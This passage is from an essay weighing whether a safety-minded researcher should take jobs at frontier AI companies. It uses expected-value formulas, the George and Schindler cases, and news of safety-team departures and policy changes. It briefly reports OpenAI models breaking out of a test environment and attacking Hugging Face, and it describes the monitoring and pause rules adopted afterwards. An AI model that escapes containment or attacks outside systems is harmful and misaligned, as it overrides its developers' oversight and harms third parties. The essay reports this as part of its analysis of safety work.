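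She can then treat herself as she treated the previous evaluators, giving her initial estimate the same weight as four past cases. If she spoke up in one case out of four, r becomes (0.8 × 4 + 1) ÷ 8, or about 0.53. If she spoke up in three, r is about 0.78. With m at 0.6, an r of 0.53 would make her decision term slightly negative, about −0.11. She should ask a former colleague to go through the list with her, because people easily forget the times they said nothing.

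Before she starts, Ines should also write down what would make her object and what would make her leave. Her list could include a manager telling her to remove a dangerous result from a report, or the company moving her to work that no longer reduces risk. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try for other roles instead.

Her views may change for good reasons, so she should also write down what evidence would make her less worried. Carlsmith had published many of his views on AI before he joined Anthropic, but he didn't want to rule out learning things that would bring his opinions closer to his colleagues'. If Ines becomes less worried after seeing such evidence, she has probably learned something, but if she becomes less worried without seeing any, she should suspect that her surroundings have changed her mind.

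Someone outside the company should have a copy of these notes and talk to Ines about them every few months. 80,000 Hours advises against socializing only with people whose income depends on the company's success. At least one of Ines's advisers should be less worried about AI than she is, because the others may not notice if she is raising too many false alarms. She would have to agree with the company in advance on what she can tell her advisers, since many of the facts will be confidential.

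Finally, she should make sure she can afford to leave. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or his shares lost their value. Ines could ask for more of her pay in cash, save enough to live on while she looks for another job, and sell her shares when she can. Selling may take a while. According to Fore, Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings, which would still leave them with at least 55%.

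## Jobs whose ordinary work may do harm

In the estimates so far, b, the value of the job's ordinary work, is positive. But most jobs at frontier AI companies are capability jobs, and someone who fears a catastrophe may think that the ordinary work in these jobs does harm. If so, b is negative, and a hire who is better at the work than the replacement does more harm, though her safety motivation can still count in her favour.

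Suppose the company offers Ines a job training its next model instead of testing it. If b is −2 and every other number in the worked example stays the same, the output term is −2 × 0.1 = −0.2. The decision term doesn't depend on b, so it is still 0.75 when m is 0.3 and 0.15 when m is 0.7. Her total is 0.55 in the first case and −0.05 in the second. The table shows how her total changes with her competence when the replacement's competence is fixed at 1.0.

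| Ines's competence | Total if m = 0.3 | Total if m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.85 |

The company would most like to hire the Ines in the bottom row, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe would prefer the one in the top row. Philosophers were discussing jobs like this long before AI companies existed, and they disagree about whether this kind of calculation should decide whether to take the job.

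### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which Bernard Williams argues against utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much happiness they produce. Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

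George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously. The older man isn't keen on the weapons either, and he is making the offer partly because the other chemist alarms him.

Both parts of the formula favour accepting the job. George would get less of the harmful work done than his rival, and he would be more likely to hold back when he had a choice. His family would benefit too. Williams thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the job, but that many other people would doubt it.

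Williams explained this doubt in terms of integrity. Opposing these weapons is one of George's commitments, the aims that he takes most seriously and that his actions come from. A utilitarian treats a commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, which George should put aside whenever other people's plans change the total, as a rival's plans to develop the weapons faster do here. Williams thought this demand would cut a person off from his own convictions, and called it "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". His objection was about more than the guilt George would feel. If taking the job has the best consequences, a utilitarian has to regard that guilt as irrational and can't consistently give it much weight.

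Williams didn't think people should always refuse to do something terrible. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives, but their captain will free 19 of them if a visitor called Jim kills one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, though he denied that this was obvious. He thought the utilitarian answer was wrong in George's case.

Ines therefore has to consider Williams's objection separately, because making b a little more negative wouldn't account for it. She would have to ask whether she could spend her days making models more powerful and still be acting on her own convictions.

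### The petrochemical engineer

MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George, but argues that most people who consider a morally controversial career are in a different position. In his example, an altruistic engineer joins a petrochemical company mainly to give away much of her salary. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, so if the company emits no more with her than it would with the usual hire, she makes nobody worse off. If she finds ways to emit less, everyone is better off. MacAskill compares her to Jim, whose choice saves 19 people and kills nobody who would otherwise have lived.

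MacAskill also thinks integrity may not count against taking such a job. A climate campaigner's hostility to oil companies usually comes from a deeper commitment to protecting people and the environment. If working for an oil company served that commitment better, refusing would be a mistake. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working at a capitalist firm but used his earnings to support Karl Marx's research.

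This reply may apply too widely. George presumably opposes chemical weapons because of what they do to people, so by the same argument he should take the job, but MacAskill has granted that George has a strong reason not to. Whether the reply works for Ines depends on why she objects to capability work. If she objects only because it makes a catastrophe more likely, good evidence that she would lower the risk should change her mind. If she thinks it is wrong to help expose people to a danger they never agreed to, that evidence might not be enough.

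MacAskill also says there is no reason to think the engineer would cause more emissions than her replacement. But the company probably chose her because she was the better engineer, and a better engineer may help it produce more oil. Her care about emissions would have to outweigh that effect. MacAskill says only that she might reduce emissions, and most of the good in his example comes from her donations, which don't depend on her having any say over emissions.

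Making a catastrophe that would kill everyone less likely helps everybody, as reducing climate change does. But with smaller accidents, Ines might protect one group of people and endanger another by delaying one model and speeding up another. MacAskill discusses a similar case, in which a financial trader's speculation on wheat hurts different poor people from those her replacement would have hurt. He thinks it can still be right for her to take the job if she does less harm overall than her replacement would and the harm is only a side effect.

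### Schindler and working badly on purpose

One of MacAskill's examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. According to MacAskill, Schindler earned enough to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else in his place would have. Nearly everyone admires him for this, so MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to working for a harmful organisation has to explain why Schindler acted well.

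The formula also appears to favour working badly. If Ines halved her output, c_h would be about 0.5, and the output term would be −2 × (0.5 − 1.0) = 1. If she did no work at all, the term would rise to 2.

Schindler ran his factories, but Ines would have colleagues who read her code and a manager who notices missed deadlines. If she worked at half speed, people would soon stop listening to her. Suppose they overruled her every time. When m is 0.3, the replacement's choices are worth 0.45 a year more than being overruled, so Ines's total would be 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, the same as if she did the job properly. The company would also probably dismiss her within months and hire the replacement after all.

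Working badly would be dishonest too, since she would be taking a salary and misleading colleagues who rely on her. Most people excuse Schindler's deception because he was deceiving a murderous regime and had few other ways to save anyone. But Ines could resign and work elsewhere. Sabotage might even make things more dangerous, because a fault she slipped into a model's training could make the model less predictable without making it less powerful.

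MacAskill has become more cautious. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which he helped to write, treats Schindler as an extreme case that arose in an emergency. It advises against taking seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem greater than the harm. It also advises against doing things within a job that seem very wrong by ordinary standards, whatever good they might achieve.

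Ines could be open about doing less of the harmful work, for example by asking for projects that make models more reliable or by refusing some tasks. She might also keep a discovery to herself. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, which collects 11 experts' views on capability jobs, one contributor imagined an employee with an insight that would bring human-level general AI six months closer. The expert thought that telling the employer would probably do harm, but that the employee would have some discretion over whether to reveal it.

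Withholding an important idea is much more feasible than working slowly, because nobody can check for an idea that Ines never mentions. It would be an unusual case where a decision is very important and f is close to one. But few researchers will ever have such an idea, and if the company hired Ines to come up with ideas, hiding her best one isn't entirely honest either.

### The case for taking a capability job

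Many people who worry about catastrophe defend taking capability jobs by arguing that the company will fill the post anyway, and that the replacement would do nearly the same work without worrying about where it leads. A concerned researcher might cooperate more with the safety team, raise problems with managers sooner, and learn about results that the company hasn't shown its safety staff. Colleagues may find it harder to dismiss her warnings, because worrying about risk isn't her job. If concern spreads from person to person, a company with a few worried researchers on every team could become more careful than one that keeps them all in a separate department.

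Some supporters conclude that a safety-minded person should choose the least responsible companies, where the replacement would care least about safety. This fits the earlier estimate that m could be as low as 0.04 for a capability job at a company that doesn't screen for concern. If Ines had as many safety decisions to make there as an evaluator does, her decision term would be 1.14.

She would probably face far fewer safety decisions, though, because she would spend most of her time making training faster or fixing code, and someone else would decide whether to release the result. If she faced five safety decisions a year and her choice stood in one of them, the decision term would be only 0.19. With the output term at −0.2, her total would be almost zero. The company might also show its most sensitive results only to senior staff, so a junior researcher might never see the evidence she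 had hoped to act on.

One expert in *Anonymous advice* similarly distinguished senior from junior jobs. This expert favoured taking a capability job to lobby inside the company for work on AI risk only if the job was very senior. A senior researcher has more say over risky decisions, but she may also do much more to speed up AI. If b fell from −2 to −8 as she gained influence, the output term would be −0.8, and she would need to change about four times as many decisions to make up for it.

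80,000 Hours thinks that influencing a company's culture or decisions can be a bonus for people who would do good in other ways, but probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. It recommends avoiding jobs that mainly speed up AI or boost the company, unless the applicant trusts its leadership and structures enough to feel very good about helping it succeed.

### How much harm the extra work does

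The argument for taking the job assumes that the harmful work would happen anyway. Even if it would, the job offer is some evidence that Ines would do the work better than the next person, and 80,000 Hours counts this as a reason against taking a harmful job. A 10% gap in productivity lowers the value of Ines taking the job by only 0.2, but researchers can differ by much more than that. When m is 0.3, the harm from her better work cancels the benefit of her better decisions once she is about 38 percentage points more productive than her replacement.

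Hiring Ines may also increase the total amount of work done. 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at these companies as a sign that they are short of talent. If she turned down the job, it might stay empty for months. If she accepted, the runner-up might join another team at the same company, which would then employ them both. In either case, much of her work would not have been done without her.

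Suppose there is a 20% chance that all her ordinary work is additional and an 80% chance that she displaces the replacement. The output term is then 0.2 × (−2.2) + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.6. If the decision term is still 0.75, her total falls from 0.55 to 0.15. The total is negative if the chance that her work is additional is above about 28%. That chance could easily be higher at a company hiring as fast as it can find good people.

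People also disagree about how harmful capability work is. In *Anonymous advice*, one expert noted that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine learning conference in 2021, so another researcher would have increased their number by only 1/6,000. The expert expected a concerned person's influence on the field to matter much more. But a small share of a very large harm can still be large. Another contributor thought that a few top researchers and engineers are responsible for much of the field's progress. In this contributor's view, someone that talented has twice the impact by choosing safety work over capability work, because doing so both slows AI down and speeds up safety research.

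The harm also depends on the kind of work. In 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that training larger models on more data probably sped up AI the most, and that adapting finished models and building products with them sped it up less. Products still bring in money that can pay for the next model. If Ines joined a product team, b might be −0.5, and the output term would be only −0.05.

For some capability work, b might even be positive. If researchers slow down while the world keeps building more computers, later progress could be faster and more dangerous. A company that is much more careful than its rivals might also reduce the risk by staying ahead of them. 80,000 Hours takes these arguments seriously but still thinks it is a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI. Ines should be wary of accepting these arguments too easily, because the salary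 would give her a reason to believe them.

### Respectability and refusal

Critics object that safety-minded employees make a company look more trustworthy than it is. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading AI companies. Employees known to worry about catastrophe make such a description more believable, which could help a company recruit, raise money or persuade a government not to regulate it. The replacement wouldn't lend the company this credibility, so in this respect Ines's safety motivation is a reason for her not to take the job.

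The effect is probably small for a junior engineer unknown outside the company, but it could be larger for someone well known. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he accepted that people might take his move as a stronger endorsement than he intended. He tried to prevent this by writing publicly that the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. But even a frank warning can help the company. Fortune notes that sceptics have seen AI companies' own warnings as a way of making their products seem all-powerful.

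Refusing the job might also influence other people. Fortune (2026) reported in September that employees of AI companies were asking former colleagues to consider whether they still wanted to help build a potentially catastrophic technology. One expert in *Anonymous advice* argued that the culture would benefit if all conscientious people refused capability work until there was a better plan for making AI safe, and that anyone who joins anyway weakens this effect.

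A large boycott would change both terms of the estimate. Suppose so many concerned people refused the jobs that the company had to hire people with a competence of 0.8, none of whom cared about catastrophe. If Ines took one of the jobs, the output term would be −0.6, because she would be much better at the work than the person she displaced. The decision term would rise to 1.2, because that person would have been unconcerned about catastrophe. Her total would be 0.6, about the same as without the boycott.

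By this calculation, a boycott does little good if the company can still fill every job, because the people it hires make worse decisions about safety. It works much better if jobs stay empty, since each empty job prevents about two units of harm a year. But the calculation leaves out what happens when others see Ines break the boycott. If two equally productive people followed her into jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, the extra harm would probably exceed any good she could do from inside.

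### Whether Ines may take the job

A positive total doesn't settle whether it would be right for Ines to take the job. 80,000 Hours argues that there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing work you think is harmful, even if someone else would certainly do it in your place.

Without a separate moral limit, the fact that somebody else would do the job could justify almost anything. *If you want to do the most good*, a post on an Oxford practical ethics blog, points out that this reasoning could justify dealing drugs or dropping a nuclear bomb. MacAskill rules out what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man, partly because a morally sensitive person would be very unlikely to manage such work and partly because it would damage an altruist's reputation. The post replies that people who commit terrible crimes often think of themselves as good, and that drug dealers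 are admired in some places while many people despise bankers.

In a comment on the post, Richard Yetter Chappell suggested drawing the line at work that is wrong in itself, such as gross violations of people's rights. A hit man violates someone's rights directly, but a trader who follows the law may do harm only indirectly, as a small part of a much larger system. Chappell thought it reasonable to consider what the replacement would do in a job like the trader's.

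The post's author answered with an example in which ten hit men each give a victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. Together they kill him, and it seems wrong to be any one of them. Capability research is similar in that no employee could cause a catastrophe alone. But the hit men intend the death, whereas AI researchers are trying to build something useful and may believe that it will be safe. Ines doesn't share that belief, so she would knowingly add to a danger that her colleagues may not see.

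80,000 Hours offers rough figures for when benefits can justify harm. Its impression is that many people would permit a serious harm if the benefits were 100 times as large, though people with different moral views might accept 10 times or require more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough.

With m at 0.3, Ines's better decisions are worth 0.75. If she counts only the 0.2 of harm she adds compared with the replacement, the benefits are nearly four times the harm. If she counts all 2.2 of harm from her own work, the benefits are only about a third of the harm. 80,000 Hours treats replaceability as a reason to lower its estimate of the harm from finance jobs, which supports counting only the added harm. Williams's view that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves supports counting all the harm from her work.

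80,000 Hours also asks whether the people who end up worse off have consented. Most people whom advanced AI might endanger haven't agreed to the risk. MacAskill could reply that Ines doesn't need their consent if she lowers the risk to everyone, but that reply holds only if her estimate is right, and she has found that she should expect it to be wrong by a factor of about four. If the true decision term were a quarter of 0.75, it would be slightly smaller than the harm she added, and she would have made things worse.

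The candidate is also more likely to err in her own favour. 80,000 Hours warns that people tend to be too optimistic about an option that looks unusually good, and should be especially careful when they would gain money or status from the harm. It adds that nobody should be certain that only consequences matter, a view that 24% of 931 professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards in a survey.

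Often a less harmful job is nearly as good, and in Ines's case one is better. On the same assumptions, with m at 0.3, she would add 0.95 a year as an evaluator and 0.55 in the capability job, so she can choose the evaluator's job without deciding whether Williams or MacAskill is right.

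## Safety jobs at frontier AI companies

If Ines wants her ordinary work to reduce risk, she could look beyond evaluation to alignment research, release policy and security. Her motives would matter less in jobs where the company has its own reasons to want the safer choice, as it often does.

### What the job-holder decides

Alignment researchers have the most say over what they study. Some topics, such as getting a model to follow instructions more reliably, also make the model a better product. Others, such as catching deception by models more capable than today's, may earn the company nothing for years. If somebody else picked a good topic, a researcher who only wanted interesting results could run the experiments about as well as someone motivated by safety. But if that researcher chose the topics, they would probably drift towards ones that please the product teams.

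The choice of topic can determine whether the work reduces risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control. But 80,000 Hours notes that it also arguably sped up the field, because a model that does what people want is more useful. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall, though people disagree about which research does.

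Critics of OpenAI have argued that researchers are pulled away from safety work gradually. In their account, a manager never orders a researcher to stop safety work but keeps suggesting projects that would help a product. She eventually asks whether a project could possibly help safety, instead of which project would help most. Others reply that people who join to do safety research have rarely ended up doing other work against their will. Both may be right, since a researcher who has drifted in this way wouldn't feel that anyone had forced her.

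An evaluator decides how hard to push a model, which dangerous abilities to look for, and when to take a result to a manager. With an established set of tests and a fixed pass mark, Tom would do nearly as well as Ines. He would do worse if a model failed a test but came oddly close to passing, because he would have little reason to spend another day finding out why. Evaluators also depend on other people to give them time. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, a description the company considered unfair. With only a few days, Ines might never get the chance to ask for two more weeks.

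People who work on release policy write the thresholds, safeguards and safety reports that a launch requires. A competent hire who is indifferent to safety could compile accurate test results, but might word a threshold so vaguely that no model would ever clearly cross it. A single clause could matter far more than an ordinary decision, because other companies may adopt similar policies. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. But leadership can rewrite the clause later. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

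Motives probably matter least in security jobs. A company that cares only about profit still doesn't want a competitor to steal its models, so even someone who never thinks about catastrophe has good reason to stop thieves. If p_s − p_u is only 0.05, and f and m are both 0.3, Ines's decision term is 0.15. If she is 30% better at the work than her replacement, her output term is 0.6. For a security job, she should therefore give more weight to her skill and to whether the company could find anyone else.

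Ines's motives would matter more when security slows down the company's own research. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI then tightened its rules. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule would make Tom pause in doubtful cases too, which lowers p_s − p_u. But if he were impatient to restart a training run, he might still accept a weaker explanation than Ines would.

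### What happened to Superalignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led it. The company publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power, according to Lawfare. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He said his team had struggled to get enough computing power for crucial research.

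Sutskever was about as senior as an employee can be, and both men evidently cared about the problem. They could decide what to study but apparently couldn't make the company keep its promise about computing power. So a safety job can have a high f for research topics but a low f for the resources to study them.

Leike's successor also cared about safety. John Schulman, another co-founder who worked on alignment, took over his responsibilities and left three months later for Anthropic, where Leike had gone. OpenAI's safety work suffered mainly because the team no longer existed. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that a replacement takes over the same job with the same powers.

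Suppose Ines is already an evaluator and the company would abolish her post if she left. By staying, she adds all of her ordinary work, worth 2.2, and makes decisions that a manager would otherwise make. If managers make the safer choice 40% of the time, as assumed earlier, having her make those decisions is worth another 1.2. The total of 3.4 is much more than the 0.95 she adds compared with a replacement whose m is 0.3, but it is an upper limit because other teams would probably take on some of her work if she left.

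One departure can also lead to others. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for human-level general AI, resigned because he thought he could be more effective outside the company, and partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI disbanded his team. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, later gave his departure and the team's disbanding as reasons for her resignation, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

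### The heads of preparedness

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks. No head of the team has lasted a year. The early leadership changes in the table come from Obsolete, and the latest come from *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

| Period | Who was in charge | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
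| July 2024 to spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He moved to a team working on healthcare |
| Spring 2025 to February 2026 | Several teams, with a committee under Sandhini Agarwal handling governance | OpenAI advertised for a new head |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He turned to the risks of AI that improves itself |
| Since July 2026 | Separate leaders for different risks, under Saachi Jain | OpenAI denies that it has disbanded the team |

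These changes don't show that OpenAI replaced worried people with indifferent ones. *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic* reports that Scandinaro came from a safety job at Anthropic and, on joining, warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". The heads may have differed more in power than in motivation. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". If Ines were competing for a post like this, she might set m as high as 0.7, and she should find out how much authority comes with the title.

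OpenAI also reorganised its wider safety staff in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the company put them under Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Combining safety with research might give safety staff earlier access to research plans, but it also means that an executive responsible for research progress settles disputes between the two groups.

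David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, work that closely matched Ines's concerns. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he argued that the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care, and that AI now needs safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to.

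Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. There is no reported link with Robinson's resignation. Even if the dismissals were justified, they might make the remaining staff more cautious about whom they tell when they find something alarming.

### Departures from other companies

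Anthropic has also lost prominent safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, left in February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. That is a reason to be cautious about r even at a company with many worried employees. It is weaker evidence about f, because Sharma didn't describe a decision his managers overruled.

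So many xAI employees announced departures that month that Axios' *AI+* (2026) joked about struggling to keep up. But people leave young companies for many reasons. To learn anything about m, Ines would need to know which of the departing employees held safety jobs and who replaced them.

Less is publicly known about what Google DeepMind's safety staff have done. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in spring 2025 without a safety report, despite having voluntarily committed to publish such reports. Someone in a safety job there may have objected and been overruled, or the report may have been late.

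### Why these cases are weak tests

The study of Russian procurement officials used 65,000 switches to separate the effects of individuals from those of their organisations. AI safety posts have changed hands only a few times, and company policy usually changed at about the same time. OpenAI published its revised framework the day after Candela announced his move, so anyone comparing the company before and after he left would also be comparing two sets of rules.

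OpenAI spread out its preparedness work at the end of July 2026, and in August it paused some training and imposed stricter monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face explains the August changes much better than the reorganization does. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that the incident had started a broader change in how AI companies think about building larger models safely. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that breaking up a central safety team makes a company more careful.

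A company's priorities can also cause safety staff to leave. Leike left because he disagreed with the company's priorities, so his departure couldn't have caused the problems he complained about. A company that has already decided to move faster may choose a successor who agrees. The public also hears mostly from people who resign in frustration. An evaluator who quietly persuades her manager to delay a launch has no reason to write about it, so published accounts probably make f look lower than it is.

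### Whether staff or leaders decide

Some people think that a few concerned employees do the most good where concern is rare, because they would ask questions that nobody else at the company would ask. 80,000 Hours suggests that an employee can become an organisation's "conscience", especially if it is small, by taking harm seriously and discussing it with colleagues. An employee can also organise complaints, report wrongdoing or resign. But 80,000 Hours thinks these actions often make no difference and can backfire.

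The opposing view is that leaders and competition determine what a company does, and that an individual employee's choices are usually overridden. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of human-level general AI were becoming "increasingly marginalized". Leaders also seem to have plenty of warnings already. One researcher told Fortune that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If the most powerful people at a company are already worried and still press ahead, hiring another worried evaluator may not change much.

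Rivals can also undo a company's restraint. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models in a dispute over limits on their use. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. An employee who persuades her company to refuse something may therefore prevent less harm than she expects. This lowers L in the formula, even if no one overrules her choice.

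In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals were doing. An evaluator who found that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger that commitment. Now the company's leaders can treat the same finding as advice and also consider how far ahead their competitors are.

Suppose four of Ines's 20 decisions bear on whether to pause. If her finding used to stand in half of those four and now stands in a tenth, and her influence over the other 16 hasn't changed, her average f falls only from 0.3 to 0.22. Her decision term could fall much further, because she has lost most of her influence over the decisions that matter most. But the old commitment may have given her less influence than it appeared to, because the company was always free to rewrite it.

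It is harder to tell what the staff's fears about unreleased models imply for f. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said many employees share these fears. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Both companies said they might slow down. If so many people are worried, m is probably high at both, which leaves Ines less to add.

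The companies have trained these models but not released them, so staff may have more influence over releases than over training. But a company can have other reasons not to release a model. Anthropic described one unreleased model as an exploratory version that it had never intended to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's staff still use the model heavily for coding and generating data. Ines should therefore estimate f separately for training, internal use and release, because an evaluator who can delay a launch may have no say over what the company does with the model in the meantime.

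OpenAI slowed down in August after finding that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. This is the best recent evidence that a safety finding can hold up against commercial pressure. The company said it paused part of its training for two weeks, and it put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also accepted monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. These steps were expensive, and OpenAI took them while preparing to sell shares to the public.

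OpenAI did less than its framework seemed to require. The framework promised to "halt further development" at the critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, 2026), but some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. By September OpenAI was planning a broad release, with only trusted testers getting the strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The finding changed the timing and terms of the release but did not prevent it.

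It also came after models had attacked a real company, when almost any evaluator would have raised the alarm. So f may have been high in August, but p_s − p_u was probably close to zero. To know whether concerned staff make a difference, Ines would need to see doubtful results from before the attack, which companies rarely publish.

Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. Having more worried employees evidently doesn't guarantee more pauses. But Anthropic may have had less reason to pause, since the companies had different models and safeguards.

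### An evaluator at two companies

Suppose Ines has offers for the same evaluation job at two companies. One has many concerned staff and asks applicants about their motivation, so she takes m from her earlier estimates for employers that screen. The other has few concerned staff and doesn't ask. She expects managers at the second company to disagree with her more often, and to trust her less when they do. She sets p_s − p_u to 0.15, the middle value from the experiment with campaign workers. Her r is 0.8, and she would face 20 safety decisions a year at either company.

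| | Many concerned staff | Few concerned staff |
|---|---|---|
| m, range | 0.46 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| m, middle value | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| f, range | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| f, middle value | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Decision term, range | 0.12 to 0.41 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
| Decision term, middle values | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The replacement at the second company would care much less about safety, so the gap between r and m is 0.5 there and 0.3 at the first company. But in the second job, Ines's choice would stand in only two decisions a year instead of six. With the middle values, the first job is better even though she differs less from her replacement. If nobody else who might get the second job would act on safety motivation, m would be zero and her decision term would rise only to 0.24, still below the first job's 0.27. With m at 0.3, the second job would be better only if f were above 0.18.

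Her better ordinary work adds 0.2 at either company, which brings the totals to 0.47 and 0.35. Both are less than the 0.5 she could add in her best alternative, but the ranges overlap so much that she could easily be wrong about which job is best.

There is also good reason to think the calculation favours the first company too much. If Tom got the job there and didn't ask for more testing, a worried colleague might ask instead. Suppose colleagues would correct half of the cases in which an evaluator doesn't make the safer choice. The difference between Ines and her replacement would then be half as large, and her decision term would fall from 0.27 to about 0.14. The second company might have nobody to correct Tom, in which case her decision term there would stay at 0.15. The second job would then be better if colleagues at the first company would correct more than about 44% of these cases.

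People who favour working where concern is rare could therefore be right even if managers there usually ignore their evaluators. It depends on whether Ines's colleagues at the more concerned company would notice the same problems without her. She could ask former evaluators at both companies about the last time they disagreed with a manager. At the more concerned company, she would want to know whether someone else had already raised the problem, and at the less concerned one, whether raising it had changed anything.

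## Posts in government agencies and on standards committees

Ines could also test AI models for a government, or help write the standards that companies have to meet. She would no longer work for managers who want to launch quickly. But politicians decide who runs an agency and how much of its work it publishes, and a standards committee will adopt her wording only if most of the other members accept it. So she has to estimate what powers come with the post and how long she would hold it.

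### Leadership of the US center in 2026

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of AISI. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. According to the Post's anonymous sources, officials were concerned that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. One source said some senior White House figures hadn't known about the appointment in advance.

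The Commerce Department's account is different. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, without explaining why. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, thought it obvious that Burns had lost the post because of his association with Anthropic. Ball said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* gives the same reason for the removal but relies on the same Post report, so the direct evidence comes from a few anonymous people. None of these accounts mentions an objection to Burns's views on safety.

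Fall had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on July 20, after three months in the post. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Mills that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary.

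Arvind Raman then became acting director. Raman also runs the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and had been in that job for only three weeks. Raman was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026). The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

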